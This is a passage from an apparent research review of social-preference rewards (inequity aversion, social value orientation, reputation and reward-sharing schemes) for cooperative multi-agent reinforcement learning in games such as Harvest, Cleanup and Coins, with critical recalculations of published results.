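SVO also benefits from the correction. With raw payoffs, the first player's observed angle under mutual cooperation is arctan(−6/−1), or about 81°, so it looks like a near-altruist even though its sentence is much shorter than the other player's. After the correction, the angle is 45°. The correction also prevents negative angles, which are ambiguous because both players observe −45° if one has 2 points and the other has −2.

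The correction makes the players' payoffs equal in this example because one player's payoffs are the other's minus five. In another game that Demir and colleagues take from the literature, one player's payoffs range from 2 to 13 and the other's from 2 to 15, and mutual cooperation gives them 10 and 13. The corrected values are 0.73 and 0.85, so two full cooperators still look unequal.

An agent can also avoid comparing payoffs across players, as in the seat-swapping method of Morri and colleagues. Agents trained this way still reached the highest joint return in a Prisoner's Dilemma where one player's payoffs were 4, 3, 1 and 0 and the other's were 9, 7, −2 and −4.

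### Changing the penalty in longer games

In a grid game nobody knows the best and worst possible incomes in advance, so Demir and colleagues use each agent's own record. If e is an agent's smoothed reward, the corrected value is

ê = (e − e_min) / (e_max − e_min)

where e_min and e_max are the lowest and highest values that the agent has had so far. Suppose two agents in Harvest each eat an apple every ten steps, but one earns 0.5 per apple and the other 1.5. With the γλ of 0.891 used in these experiments, their smoothed rewards average about 0.46 and 1.38. Each is at about 63% of its own maximum, so the corrected gap is zero.

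The second change multiplies each agent's social weights by a number φ, so that agents with more effect on the environment have a stronger reason to consider others. The designer sets φ by hand.

The third change limits each agent to information it can get locally. An agent receives the current ê of every agent in view. For an agent out of view, it uses the most recent figure held by any agent it can see. If A sees B, and B saw C twenty steps ago, A uses B's twenty-step-old figure for C. Agents therefore still have to report truthfully how well they are doing.

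### Unequal coins, apples and beams

The experiments used independent Q-learning, in which each agent learns to predict the return from each action and usually takes the action with the highest predicted return. Demir and colleagues trained selfish agents, agents with the original inequity aversion or SVO (with a target of 45°), and agents with the corrected versions. Training lasted 5 million steps, with ten runs per condition. The paper reports learning curves but no table of final scores, so the direction of each effect is clearer than its size.

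In the first version of Coins, one agent earned 0.5 per coin and the other 1.5. When an agent took the other's coin, the coin's owner lost twice what it normally earned per coin: 1 for the low-reward agent and 3 for the high-reward agent. Selfish agents took coins of either colour and averaged about zero reward. The original inequity aversion produced some cooperation, but less from the high-reward agent. With corrected inequity aversion, both agents learned to take only their own coins, and learned sooner. The original SVO did little better than selfishness, but with corrected SVO, agents took mostly their own coins.

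The second version of Coins gave both agents 1 point per coin, but whenever one agent (the "spawn-biased" agent) took the other's coin, only its own coins appeared for the next 25 steps. This put the spawn-biased agent at a disadvantage among selfish agents, because the other agent stole many of those coins. Inequity aversion and SVO both helped, and their corrected versions led to more cooperation or led to it faster.

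Harvest had ten agents, five earning 0.5 per apple and five earning 1.5. They could remove one another from play for 25 steps but couldn't impose fines. Selfish agents overharvested, and the low-reward agents were more aggressive. With inequity aversion, the low-reward agents stopped moving and left the apples to the others. Demir and colleagues attribute this to the large penalty for earning less than others. In the example above, a low-reward agent with the envy weight of 3 used here would lose about 1.5 points per step while earning 0.05. Eating would reduce that penalty, so standing still is probably a failure to learn rather than the best response.

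With SVO in Harvest, both types of agent fired equally often, but the high-reward agents spent more time out of play, which suggests that the low-reward agents were targeting them to close the reward gap. The corrected SVO removed this difference. With corrected inequity aversion, all ten agents harvested and there was less firing.

In a final version of Harvest, five agents had a wider beam and all agents earned the same per apple. Inequity aversion raised returns above those of selfish agents but widened the gap between agents with the wider beam and the rest. The corrected versions of inequity aversion narrowed the gap and reduced conflict, but Demir and colleagues don't report a further rise in returns.

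### How much the correction explains

The experiments tested all three changes together, so they can't show which one helped. In Coins, every agent sees the whole board, so local feedback makes no difference. Local feedback does make a difference in Harvest, but there is no comparison with agents that had the other two changes and full information. The claim that local information works as well as global information is therefore largely untested.

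The weights are another possible explanation. The corrected versions multiplied the original social weights by these values of φ:

| Agent | Inequity aversion, Coins | SVO, Coins | Inequity aversion, Harvest | SVO, Harvest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-reward | 4 | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| High-reward | 12 | 6 | 6 | 1.5 |
| Standard | 13.5 | 4.5 | 4 | 1 |
| Spawn-biased | 8 | 1.5 | – | – |
| Wide beam | – | – | 6 | 1.5 |

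The weights have to increase somewhat because the corrected gaps never exceed 1. But the original methods used one setting for all agents, which the researchers checked in games with equal players, while the corrected methods used a separate setting for each type of agent. In the second version of Coins and the final version of Harvest, agents that all cooperate earn the same anyway, so raw comparisons are already fair, and stronger weights could account for much of the improvement.

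The values don't consistently follow the principle behind them either. In the first version of Coins, the low-reward agent has the lower weight even though its thefts do more damage (3 points versus 1). The spawn-biased agent also has the lower weight, even though its thefts affect the board more than its partner's do. In Coins, the 3:1 ratio of the high-reward agent's weight to the low-reward agent's matches the ratio of their rewards. It may only compensate for a mismatch of units, since the high-reward agent's penalty is based on corrected values but is weighed against a coin worth three times as much.

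SVO also did worse than inequity aversion in Coins when the two players were equal, even with the best settings that Demir and colleagues found, so unequal rewards aren't the only reason it did badly.

### Is an agent's record a measure of its potential?

The correction assumes that the best and worst rewards an agent has experienced show what it could achieve. Demir and colleagues report that the ranges settled early in training and clearly reflected the difference in rewards. But a range can also settle because an agent never gets a better chance. If other agents keep it away from the orchard and its smoothed reward never exceeds 0.5, the correction treats 0.5 as the best it could do.

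Past overharvesting can also distort the comparison. Suppose two agents each have a smoothed reward of 2 and a minimum of 0. The first reached 10 in the past by stripping a patch, and the second has never exceeded 2. Their corrected values are 0.2 and 1, so the restrained agent incurs a guilt penalty for being ahead of the one that overharvested.

Something like this may have happened in the second version of Coins, where the spawn-biased agent had a wider range because its thefts provoked more thefts in return. Its range reflected how both agents had behaved as well as what it could earn. If two agents both have a smoothed reward of 1, but their ranges are −4 to 3 and −1 to 3, the correction changes their rewards to 0.71 and 0.5, making equal rewards unequal.

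Large fines would cause more trouble. In the original Cleanup, a single fine of 50 could widen an agent's range to between −50 and 4. Any smoothed reward from 0 to 4 would then be corrected to a value between 0.93 and 1, so the agent would look well off almost regardless of how much it ate.

### Equal outcomes or proportionate ones

The correction also changes what counts as fair. Suppose two agents divide 12 apples, and one earns 1.5 points per apple while the other earns 0.5. Three common aims lead to three divisions:

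| Aim | Apples | Points | Total points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest total | 12 and 0 | 18 and 0 | 18 |
| Largest product of the two incomes | 6 and 6 | 9 and 3 | 12 |
| Highest income for the poorer agent | 3 and 9 | 4.5 and 4.5 | 9 |

Original inequity aversion favours the last division because it equalises points. The corrected version favours the middle one, where each agent gets half of the most it could have earned. Someone who prefers equal outcomes would object that the correction accepts the 3:1 difference in income as natural, and someone who prefers proportionate outcomes would reply that equal incomes reduce the group's total by a quarter here and penalise an agent for something it can't change.

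The choice matters in the first version of Coins. If the high-reward agent steals a coin, it gains 1.5 and the owner loses 1, for a total of 0.5. The total is also 0.5 if it leaves the coin and the owner collects it, so whether it should leave the coin depends entirely on how the points should be shared.

The middle aim in the table, called proportional fairness, is to maximise the product of incomes, which is the same as maximising the sum of their logarithms. *Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov Games* (Xu, Lemlouma and colleagues, 2026) trained seven agents in Cleanup on this aim, and they collected about 120 apples per episode. Agents trained on the group's total reward collected about 40, and only two of them learned to harvest. The lower figure reflects the difficulty of learning from a shared reward, not a flaw in the aim of maximising the total. All seven agents earned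 the same reward per apple.

The advantage was much smaller with a different training method. *α-fair Heterogeneous Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Lemlouma and colleagues, 2026) used a formula with one parameter that shifts the aim from the largest total reward, through proportional fairness, toward helping the poorest agent. Higher values generally led to more equal shares, but in Cleanup, agents trained with the fairer aims collected hardly more apples than agents trained to maximize the total. Training became unstable when the aim depended mostly on the worst performer.

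Xu and colleagues also object that inequity aversion, in both its original and corrected forms, makes rewards depend on history. The same action in the same situation can bring different rewards, so standard guarantees about learning no longer apply. Their own method has such guarantees, but its agents pursue one shared aim, need to observe the full state of the game and can't receive negative rewards.

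Evidence from people doesn't settle which idea of fairness works better. In *Using deep reinforcement learning to promote sustainable human behaviour* (2024), players received allocations from a common pool and chose how much to give back. When allocations were equal, the pool often collapsed quickly. Allocations in proportion to what players gave back produced a larger surplus but shut some players out and increased inequality. A mixture of the two produced more surplus than equal allocation and less inequality than proportional allocation. But the proportional shares depended on what players had contributed, not on what they were capable of earning.

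Equality and efficiency can also go together. *Evolution of cooperation in asymmetric commons dilemmas* (Janssen and Rollins, 2012) describes field experiments in which the groups that used a shared resource most efficiently also divided it more equally. In *Fair Contracts in Principal-Agent Games with Heterogeneous Types*, Tłuczek, Villin and Dimitrakakis (2026) equalised outcomes among unequal learning agents without reducing overall performance, but this required a separate party to offer the agents contracts.

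Hauser, Hilbe and colleagues (2019) found in *Social dilemmas among unequals* that groups did best when the players whose contributions were most productive also had the most to contribute. When the less productive players had more, cooperation quickly broke down.

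## Selfish partners, strangers and people

In most of the experiments so far, every agent in a group had the same kind of added reward. Agents may also meet three kinds of players with different rewards. A selfish learner adapts, so an agent may teach it to cooperate or to exploit others. An unfamiliar partner with a fixed policy doesn't learn, so the agent must adapt to it. People have preferences and expectations that no designer chose.

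Selfish learners are a problem for any method that doesn't respond to them. Agents penalized for earning more than others keep contributing while a selfish agent earns more than they do. Reciprocators and the switching agents of Morri and colleagues did lead selfish learners to cooperate, but mostly in simple two-player games.

### What an agent must expect of its partner

Whether a preference leads to cooperation also depends on what an agent expects its partner to do. Hashidate studies this with a simple form of altruism, in which a player's utility is its own payoff plus α times the other player's. This utility is the weighted form of SVO with α = tan θ.

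Let T be the payoff for exploiting a cooperator, R for mutual cooperation, P for mutual defection and S for being exploited. If a player expects its partner to cooperate with probability q, cooperation is the better choice when α is above

(q(T − R) + (1 − q)(P − S)) / (q(R − S) + (1 − q)(T − P)).

The top line is what the player expects to lose by cooperating, and the bottom line is what its partner expects to gain. The table compares two games, one where greed (T − R) is larger than fear (P − S) and one where fear is larger.

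| Preference and payoffs (T, R, P, S) | Needed to cooperate with a sure cooperator | Needed to cooperate with a sure defector |
|---|---|---|
| Altruism (5, 3, 1, 0) | α above 0.67 | α above 0.25 |
| Altruism (2, 1, 0, −2) | α above 0.33 | α above 1 |
| Inequity aversion (5, 3, 1, 0) | Guilt above 0.4 | No weight is enough |

In the first game, an agent between the two thresholds, such as one with α = 0.5 (an angle of about 27°), does the opposite of what it expects its partner to do, as in Chicken.

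More altruism can therefore lower cooperation. If the partner's α rises above 0.67, the partner always cooperates, and the moderately altruistic agent's best reply is to defect. The agent then gets 5 points and the partner gets 0. Inequity-averse agents don't have this problem, since they are most willing to cooperate when they expect their partner to cooperate too.

### Two outcomes with the same preferences

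When fear is larger than greed, expecting cooperation makes an altruist more willing to cooperate. Hashidate shows that the same population can then end up in either of two states. In the game with payoffs of 2, 1, 0 and −2, suppose that players' altruism is spread evenly from 1/3 to 1, and that each player knows only its own. Everyone then cooperates if they all expect cooperation, and defects if they all expect defection.

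The second state is very fragile in this example, though. If players expect 10% of the others to cooperate, the formula implies that 14% will. If they then expect 14%, 20% will, and so on until everybody cooperates. Learning agents try actions at random, so they would probably leave universal defection quickly.

Inequity aversion gives a different result in the same game. Hashidate spreads envy weights evenly from 0 to 1 and guilt weights evenly from 0 to 3, and finds two stable states, one where nobody cooperates and one where 86% of players do. The tipping point between them is at 39%. But the model is defined only for guilt weights below 1, and two-thirds of the players in this example have higher ones.

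With guilt spread from 0 to 1 instead, the same formula leaves universal defection as the only equilibrium. Even if all players expect everyone to cooperate, only 75% do. If they expect 75% to cooperate, 42% do, and if they expect 42%, almost nobody does. The 25% who would defect even against a partner sure to cooperate are enough to end cooperation.

Another of Hashidate's propositions, about players who know each other's altruism, fails a direct check. It implies that two completely selfish players both cooperate in this game. But a selfish player never cooperates, because defecting earns it 2 instead of 1 against a cooperator and 0 instead of −2 against a defector. The claim that a more altruistic partner makes cooperation less likely when fear exceeds greed comes from the same proposition. That claim describes how often one player must cooperate to keep the other indifferent between cooperating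 and defecting, not whether cooperating is worthwhile.

### When players doubt their own estimates

Hashidate also considers players who don't fully trust their beliefs about others. Such a player acts as if its partner were probably less altruistic than its best estimate suggests, and the difference grows as its confidence, θ, falls.

In the main example, the payoffs are 10, 5, 1 and 0, and altruism (α) is spread evenly from 0.11 to 1. A fully confident player sees a 64% probability that its partner's α is above 0.43, the level the paper treats as favourable to cooperation. The probability falls to 57% at θ = 20, 36% at θ = 5 and 1% at θ = 1. It is under one half when θ is below about 10.3, and Hashidate concludes that cooperation then unravels.

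The paper's own cutoff formula implies the opposite for this game. Greed is 5 and fear is 1, so a player needs an α of 1 to cooperate with a partner who is certain to cooperate, but only 0.11 if the partner is certain to defect. A player with α = 0.5 that expects defection gives up 1 point by cooperating and gives its partner 9, which it values at 4.5. Expecting defection should therefore make this player more cooperative. The paper's conclusion is more plausible in games where fear exceeds greed, and for inequity-averse players, who never cooperate with a partner who is certain to defect.

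### Training with varied partners

An agent that meets strangers has to work out how they behave. Madhushani and colleagues tested whether practice with a varied group of SVO agents helps. They froze the policies of their SVO agents, whose behavior varied with their angle, and trained a new agent to maximize its own reward with them. For comparison, they trained another agent the same way with frozen selfish partners.

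The researchers tested the new agents with partners from Melting Pot 2.0, a collection of games that measure how agents deal with unfamiliar players. Some partners always cooperate or always defect, some copy the agent's last move, and others stop cooperating for good after one or two defections. The table shows scores averaged over the partners in each game, where 1 is the best score of any method tested and 0 is the worst. The last row is the five-player mushroom game.

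| Game | Trained with SVO partners | Trained with selfish partners | Ordinary selfish agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stag Hunt | 0.876 | 0.856 | 0.850 |
| Chicken | 0.696 | 0.745 | 0.723 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 0.738 | 0.777 | 0.754 |
| Mushrooms | 0.619 | 0.612 | 0.660 |

Training with varied partners changed what the agent learned. In Stag Hunt, it tended to cooperate with cooperators and defect against defectors, whereas the agent trained with selfish partners always defected. In Chicken, it tended to defect against cooperators and cooperate with defectors, which is the best reply in that game. This didn't raise its score there, partly because many of the test partners mostly defect.

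In the Prisoner's Dilemma, both agents learned to defect whatever their partner did. Each SVO partner either cooperated or defected regardless of how the agent behaved, so defection was the best reply to all of them, and the agents couldn't learn that cooperating might earn them more reward with a partner that responded to their behavior.

The advantage in Stag Hunt is also very small. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the two agents' scores differed by about twice as much (0.039) even though both always defected, and Madhushani and colleagues couldn't explain why.

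Adding earlier, less skilled versions of the same partners helped more in the mushroom game, raising the score to 0.764 with SVO partners and 0.846 with selfish ones. Variety in skill therefore mattered more there than variety in preferences. None of these results show how SVO agents perform with strangers, because the agent under test was always selfish.

### One policy for eight roles

Long and colleagues tested agents that do have social preferences. Their method, Role Play, trains a single network to play any of eight roles, which are SVO angles spaced 45° apart. Each agent gets a random role at the start of each training round. The network receives this role as an input, along with a prediction of its partner's role. A second network makes that prediction and learns by comparing its predictions with the true roles. A memory of earlier episodes helps the agent adapt to a particular partner.

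The agent's reward is 30% its own income and 70% the weighted SVO reward, so the roles are more selfish than their labels. The "prosocial" role at 45° weights the partner's income about 62% as much as the agent's own, equivalent to an angle of 32°. The "altruistic" role at 90° is equivalent to 67°.

The researchers then paired the agent with three partners it had never played with, in two-player versions of Harvest and Cleanup. One partner had learned from its own reward, one from the pair's total, and one from an inequity-averse reward with envy weight 5 and guilt weight 0.05. The table compares the pair's total reward with that of the best of four methods that first train 16 different policies and then train an agent to play with them.

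| Partner | Harvest: best other method | Harvest: Role Play at 45° | Cleanup: best other method | Cleanup: Role Play at 45° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | 21.7 | 20.5 | 11.6 | 23.4 |
| Prosocial | 25.1 | 23.6 | 8.2 | 38.1 |
| Inequity-averse | 5.0 | 15.2 | −1.2 | 23.4 |

Role Play did much better in Cleanup. In Harvest, it had a clear advantage only with the inequity-averse partner. In that pairing, it learned to dodge aggressive players and keep harvesting.

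But a high total can hide an unequal division. In Cleanup, the agent adapted to its selfish partner by accepting exploitation. It cleaned all the time, so the partner got the apples. It did the same with the inequity-averse partner, whose guilt penalty was too weak to stop that partner from eating whenever apples were available. Only the prosocial partner shared the work, and the agent then harvested whenever that partner left the orchard.

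The selfish role gives a rough idea of the alternative. At 0°, the pair's total with a selfish partner was 13.2 in Cleanup but only 6.9 in Harvest, because the agent often fired its beam there.

The test in Cleanup was also easier than the usual game. Long and colleagues disabled the beam of the selfish and inequity-averse partners, because these partners had otherwise become unresponsive after training. This meant the inequity-averse partner couldn't act on its envy. The researchers expect games with more players to be harder, since the agent would have to guess several roles at once.

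### People in Clean Up

*Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game* (Hughes, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) compared groups of people with groups of agents in Cleanup. The researchers recruited 120 people from a university's pool of psychology participants and put them in groups of five. Each group played seven episodes in which members were identifiable and seven in which they were anonymous, and half of the groups played the anonymous episodes first. Participants earned half a penny per point.

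In the identifiable condition, every player had a different colour, and bars on the screen showed how much each had recently cleaned. In the anonymous condition, the other players all had the same colour, and participants saw only their own bar.

The agents received an added reward for reputation, which compares how much each agent has recently cleaned, c, with the group's average, c̄:

−α·max(c̄ − c, 0) − β·max(c − c̄, 0)

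This has the same form as inequity aversion but compares work instead of income. The α weight was between 2.4 and 3.0 and the β weight between 0.16 and 0.20, so cleaning less than average lowered an agent's reward about 15 times as much as cleaning more than average by the same amount.

| | Identifiable | Anonymous |
|---|---|---|
| People: collective return | 1,227 | 982 |
| People: steps spent cleaning | 396 | 337 |
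| Agents: collective return | 604 | 339 |
| Agents: steps spent cleaning | 422 | 299 |

Both people and agents cleaned more and earned more when they were identifiable. Both also organised the work by taking turns at the river instead of dividing it into territories. On a scale from 0, where one player takes every turn, to 1, where all five rotate, the agents scored 0.75 when identifiable and 0.56 when anonymous. People also took turns significantly more when identifiable, and groups that took turns more tended to earn more.

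The researchers suggest that turn-taking is easier to learn than keeping to separate territories. When a cleaner returns to the orchard, the river soon fills with waste and apples stop growing, which becomes a signal for someone else to go and clean. Players who explore at random are very unlikely to stay in five separate territories for long enough to discover that this works.

Anonymous human groups still did 85% as much cleaning and earned 80% as much as identifiable groups, so the paper overstates the effect when it describes anonymity as destroying cooperation. The payoffs may explain why people kept cleaning. Participants counted as cooperators if they cleaned for at least 76 steps in an episode. A lone cooperator collected 150 apples on average, while players in groups with no cooperators collected about 110 each. This version of the game therefore had greed but no fear, and a selfish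 person had a reason to clean if nobody else did. Anonymity had a larger effect on the agents, whose return fell by 44%, compared with 20% for people.

### What the comparison implies about preferences

The game's payoffs were the same in both human conditions, yet people behaved differently. This is evidence against models in which people care only about how income is divided, at least if they know the division in both conditions. Hughes and colleagues argue that inequity aversion and SVO wouldn't predict the difference because both depend on how rewards are distributed, not on who receives them. They make a similar argument about niceness matching and the influence reward, but they tested none of the four methods.

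The researchers' reward doesn't depend on identity either, since it needs only an agent's own cleaning and the group's average. They made the agents "anonymous" by adding a lot of noise to the information about contributions. This made the reputation reward less reliable, so a drop in cooperation was to be expected. Adding similar noise to other agents' incomes might also reduce cooperation among inequity-averse agents.

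The human experiment changed the colours and the bars at the same time, so it can't show which one mattered. Participants reported caring more about what others thought of their cleaning when they were identifiable (4.03 versus 1.82 on a seven-point scale), which supports the reputation explanation. But people who can see others cleaning may also be more confident that their own effort won't be wasted. Some of the difference could therefore come from beliefs of the kind Hashidate studies rather than from concern for reputation.

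A better test would show participants everyone's contributions without revealing who made them. If people then cleaned as much as they did when identifiable, information about the group would matter more than reputation.

People and agents played only in separate groups in this study. The groups showed similar patterns, but the study did not test whether an agent with any of these rewards would cooperate with a person or be exploited by one.

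### When the payoffs change

The game's payoffs may change after training, just as the partner can. A bonus that was once strong enough may then become too weak, depending on whether it changes along with the payoffs. The table shows the weight or angle needed to make cooperation the better reply to a cooperator in a Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0.

| Preference | Original payoffs | All multiplied by 10 | 5 added to all |
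|---|---|---|---|
| Inequity aversion (guilt weight) | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Weighted SVO (angle) | 33.7° | 33.7° | 33.7° |
| Target SVO at 45° (penalty weight per radian) | 2.55 | 25.5 | 6.2 |

Scaling up the payoffs doesn't affect inequity aversion or weighted SVO, because their added terms are in the same units as the game's rewards. The target form of SVO penalises an angle, so its penalty stays the same size when payoffs grow. Adding a constant to the payoffs also weakens the target form, because incomes of 10 and 5 are closer in proportion than incomes of 5 and 0. The influence bonus doesn't grow with the payoffs either, while the Reciprocators' reward grows with the square of the payoffs.

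Altmann, Phan and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards*, tested several methods while changing the rewards during training. Depending on the run, the rewards grew steadily to five times their original size, shrank to about 2% of it, jumped more than tenfold, or rose and fell repeatedly. The learning algorithm rescales each agent's returns, so these changes made no difference to ordinary selfish learners.

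The clearest failure was MATE (Mutual Acknowledgment Token Exchange), in which agents send one another tokens that each add or subtract a fixed amount of reward. In the study's Prisoner's Dilemma, with payoffs of 0, −1, −2 and −3, each token must be worth at least 1 to make cooperation the better choice, or at least 2 if the payoffs double. Agents using MATE cooperated well when rewards were unchanged, but in nearly every test with changing rewards they cooperated substantially less, in some cases less than selfish learners.

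Inequity aversion also did badly, but the experiment doesn't show that changing rewards were responsible. Altmann and colleagues used a guilt weight of 0.05, while their payoff table implies that cooperation requires a weight above 1/3. Agents with such a weak penalty should defect even before the payoffs change. The 0.05 comes from the original grid-game experiments, where smoothed rewards made the penalty last for many steps.

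Multiplying all payoffs by the same number is also the easiest kind of change for inequity aversion to handle. If only the reward for exploiting a cooperator rises, from 5 to 5.5, the guilt weight needed for cooperation rises from 0.4 to about 0.45. An agent with a weight of 0.42 would then stop cooperating. The study changed all payoffs equally, so it didn't test changes like this.

Altmann and colleagues propose DRIVE (Dynamic Reward Incentives for Variable Exchange), which has no fixed bonus. An agent that does at least as well as it expected sends its latest reward to its neighbours. Each neighbour subtracts this from its own average reward and sends back the difference. The first agent adds the lowest difference it receives to its reward, and each neighbour takes the lowest difference it has calculated and subtracts it from its own reward.

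Suppose one player repeatedly exploits another, so the exploiter gets 0 and the victim gets −3. The exploiter sends 0, and the victim replies with −3 − 0 = −3. The exploiter's reward falls to −3 and the victim's rises to 0. This swap makes cooperation the better choice whatever the other player does. The same holds if all the payoffs are multiplied by the same positive number or shifted by the same amount. In the experiments, DRIVE kept its high level of cooperation through most of the payoff changes and recovered quickly after the rest.

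DRIVE works only if agents report honestly and learn from the adjusted reward. If an exploiter sends nothing, it keeps its reward of 0 and the victim keeps its −3. Altmann and colleagues suggest that such an agent loses the benefits of taking part, but in a two-player game the exchange would only lower the exploiter's reward. DRIVE can adapt to new payoffs, but a selfish partner can avoid its penalties by not taking part.

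## The methods measured side by side

The best-known direct comparison of these methods is a table that Jaques and colleagues published in 2019 with their influence experiments. It lists final collective returns for groups of five agents. The ratios added here compare each score with that of selfish agents.

| | Cleanup | Ratio to selfish | Harvest | Ratio to selfish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish agents | 89 | 1.0 | 485 | 1.0 |
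| Inequity aversion | 275 | 3.1 | 750 | 1.5 |
| Influence, original version | 190 | 2.1 | 1,073 | 2.2 |
| Influence through messages | 166 | 1.9 | 951 | 2.0 |
| Influence with a learned model of others | 392 | 4.4 | 588 | 1.2 |

No version of influence wins both games. Multiplying each method's two ratios gives 4.8 for inequity aversion and 4.7, 3.7 and 5.3 for the three versions of influence, so the table shows no clear overall winner.

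Jaques and colleagues took the scores for the inequity-averse agents from Hughes and colleagues rather than training those agents again. Hughes and colleagues had reported their results as learning curves, but Edward Hughes and Joel Leibo worked on both papers and may have supplied the numbers. The inequity-aversion row probably combines two kinds of agent, because guilt produced the gains in Cleanup and envy produced those in Harvest.

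The row for the original version of influence also combines different set-ups. The two games differed in the number of influencers, the measure of influence and who received a bonus. In the best Cleanup groups, agents also received a bonus for being influenced.

### Why scores from different papers can't be ranked

Scores for the same method in the same game vary widely between papers. The table shows four sets of Cleanup results in total points per episode.

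| Study | Agents | Learning algorithm | Selfish | Inequity-averse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jaques and colleagues | 5 | A3C | 89 | 275 (borrowed) |
| Mohamed and colleagues | 5 | PPO | 248 | 964 |
| Wei and colleagues | 2 | A2C | 120 | 140 |
| Guo and colleagues | 7 | PPO | 0 | not tested |

Selfish agents trained with PPO in one study scored nearly as much as inequity-averse agents trained with A3C in another. Because the learning algorithms differed, these two scores alone are not enough to conclude that inequity aversion has almost no effect.

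The studies use different versions of the games as well as different algorithms. Wei and colleagues made half of all cleaning attempts fail, and Mohamed and colleagues let agents see the whole map. In Guo and colleagues' Harvest, an empty spot with three or more apples nearby regrows with probability 0.025 per step, half the rate that Hughes and colleagues used. With only one apple nearby, the rate is a fifth of theirs. The same restraint therefore yields fewer apples.

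The measures also differ between papers. Wei and colleagues divide the total by the length of the episode, so their paper gives 0.12 where the table above has 120. They also stretch the equality scale so that 0 means one agent has everything. For two agents, an equality of 0.06 on their scale is 0.53 on the usual one.

Papers often report the best setting from a search, which favours methods that have more settings to try. Suppose a bonus has no effect, so every setting has a true average score of 100, and chance moves each measured average by about 20 points. The best of 10 settings will then score about 131 on average, and the best of 50 about 145.

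Jaques and colleagues were equally thorough in searching the settings that all their methods shared, but influence had several more to tune, including the size of the bonus and how gradually to introduce it. When they plotted the five best settings for each method instead of just the best, influence kept its advantage over the selfish and no-bonus agents. Luck is therefore less likely to explain the whole difference, but the inequity aversion scores didn't come from the same search.

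The researchers dropped the Harvest runs in which one agent never learned to collect apples. Those runs had very high totals because four harvesters deplete the apples more slowly than five, so including them would have rewarded a failure to learn. The scores therefore describe only the groups in which every agent learned to harvest. As another check, Jaques and colleagues multiplied each group's total by its equality, and the influence agents again scored higher than the selfish ones.

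### Rewarding agents for the group's total

The table of final scores leaves out an obvious rival, which is to reward each agent for what the others earn. Jaques and colleagues tested this too, using

uᵢ = rᵢ + η·Σⱼ≠ᵢ rⱼ

where η is the weight on each other agent's reward. They tried values from 0 to 2, and 0.85 worked best in both games. In a group of five, this is the weighted form of SVO with an angle of about 74°, since tan θ = 4 × 0.85.

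These agents collected more reward than selfish agents in both games but shared it very unequally. Across the whole search, every Cleanup group that scored above 20 had at least one agent with a zero or negative return.

Under the formula, an agent that is cleaning has little reason to stop. Eating an apple that another agent would otherwise take is worth 1 to it, and leaving the apple is worth 0.85, so it gains only 0.15 by eating. Another step of cleaning that gives the others 0.2 extra apples is worth 0.17, so the agent does better to keep cleaning.

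Kong, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Balance Altruism and Self-interest Based on Empathy in Mixed-Motive Games*, found a similar division in four-agent Cleanup. Agents trained on the group's total reward collected more than those trained with any other method in the study, but only two of the four earned anything. Their equality score was 0.496, almost exactly what two equal earners and two agents with nothing would produce.

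LASE, the method the paper introduces, has agents give part of their reward to those who have helped them. It collected less but had an equality of 0.802. That figure probably includes the gifts, because in the run that the paper describes in detail, one agent did all the cleaning and ate no apples, which would limit equality to 0.75 if only apples counted.

Training agents on the group's total reward failed in this version of Stag Hunt. Agents leave the game as soon as they catch something and get no share of what the others catch later. They therefore tended to wait until the last few steps, when it was often too late to hunt a stag together.

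Hughes and colleagues deliberately left the group's total reward out of their comparison. They wanted to study how altruism could emerge in individuals, and a shared reward assumes altruism from the start. That reason for excluding a shared reward doesn't apply to a designer who only wants a productive group.

### SocialJax: nine games with the same code

Guo and colleagues made a more controlled comparison in SocialJax. They trained agents on individual rewards, a common reward and the target form of SVO. They also tested partial sharing, in which each agent gives the others' rewards a fixed fraction of the weight it gives its own. The table shows seven of the nine games, and its partial sharing results use a fraction of one half.

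| Game | Individual reward | SVO at 0° | SVO at 45° | SVO at 90° | Partial sharing | Common reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cleanup | 0 | 0 | 51 | 1,411 | 1,780 | 970 |
| Harvest (open) | 67 | 80 | 68 | 255 | 283 | 420 |
| Coins | 39 | 12 | 160 | 162 | 162 | 164 |
| Mushrooms | 232 | 6 | 292 | 401 | 415 | 398 |
| Coop Mining | 446 | 210 | 416 | 648 | 741 | 726 |
| Gift Refinement | 105 | 104 | 105 | 228 | 299 | 505 |
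| Prisoner's Dilemma: Arena | 144 | 23 | 24 | 53 | 260 | 227 |

In Coop Mining, agents can mine iron alone or work together to mine gold, which is worth more. In Gift Refinement, each token an agent gives away becomes three, so agents do best if they trust one another to give tokens back.

SVO at 90° did better than SVO at 0° or 45° in every game. In Cleanup, most of the gain came between 45° and 67.5°, as the return rose to 1,060. But partial sharing matched or beat SVO at 90° in all nine games. In a seven-agent Cleanup, sharing at one half is equivalent to the weighted form of SVO at about 72°, so a weighted sum of rewards did at least as well as SVO's target for how reward is divided.

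SVO with a 90° target did worse than individual reward in the Prisoner's Dilemma. An agent with this target loses intrinsic reward whenever it keeps a share for itself, which may discourage it from interacting at all.

The results at 0° fit the earlier point that this target doesn't simply make an agent selfish. In Mushrooms, where some of the food feeds other agents, groups at 0° scored 6, while groups with individual rewards scored 232. The two sets of runs may also have differed in other ways.

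In Cleanup, agents with a common reward cleaned about as much of the river as those with partial sharing (110 tiles compared with 107) but collected 46% less. This suggests that most of the gap came from poor harvesting. Guo and colleagues attribute the gap to the difficulty of learning which actions led to a shared reward.

In Harvest, SVO groups at 90° were too restrained and left apples that they could have eaten safely. They left 38 apples on the map on average, compared with 24 for groups with a common reward, but collected far fewer apples than those groups did.

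Guo and colleagues chose the SVO penalty weight at 90° and used it at every other angle, which puts the lower angles at a disadvantage. Their results also don't show how equally agents shared the rewards. The benchmark doesn't include inequity aversion, influence or reciprocity. In the main PPO runs, all agents used one network, so they weren't independent learners, although training with separate networks produced nearly identical learning curves.

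SocialJax could greatly reduce the time needed for fairer comparisons, in which each method gets an equally thorough search of its settings and more runs. On the same hardware, it trains agents at least 50 times faster than the public versions of the Melting Pot games, with speedups of up to 400 times in Coins and 140 times in Cleanup. A billion steps of Coins take less than 3 hours, compared with an estimated 150 hours using RLlib, a widely used training library. Searching 100 settings at a billion steps each would take about 300 hours instead of 15,000.

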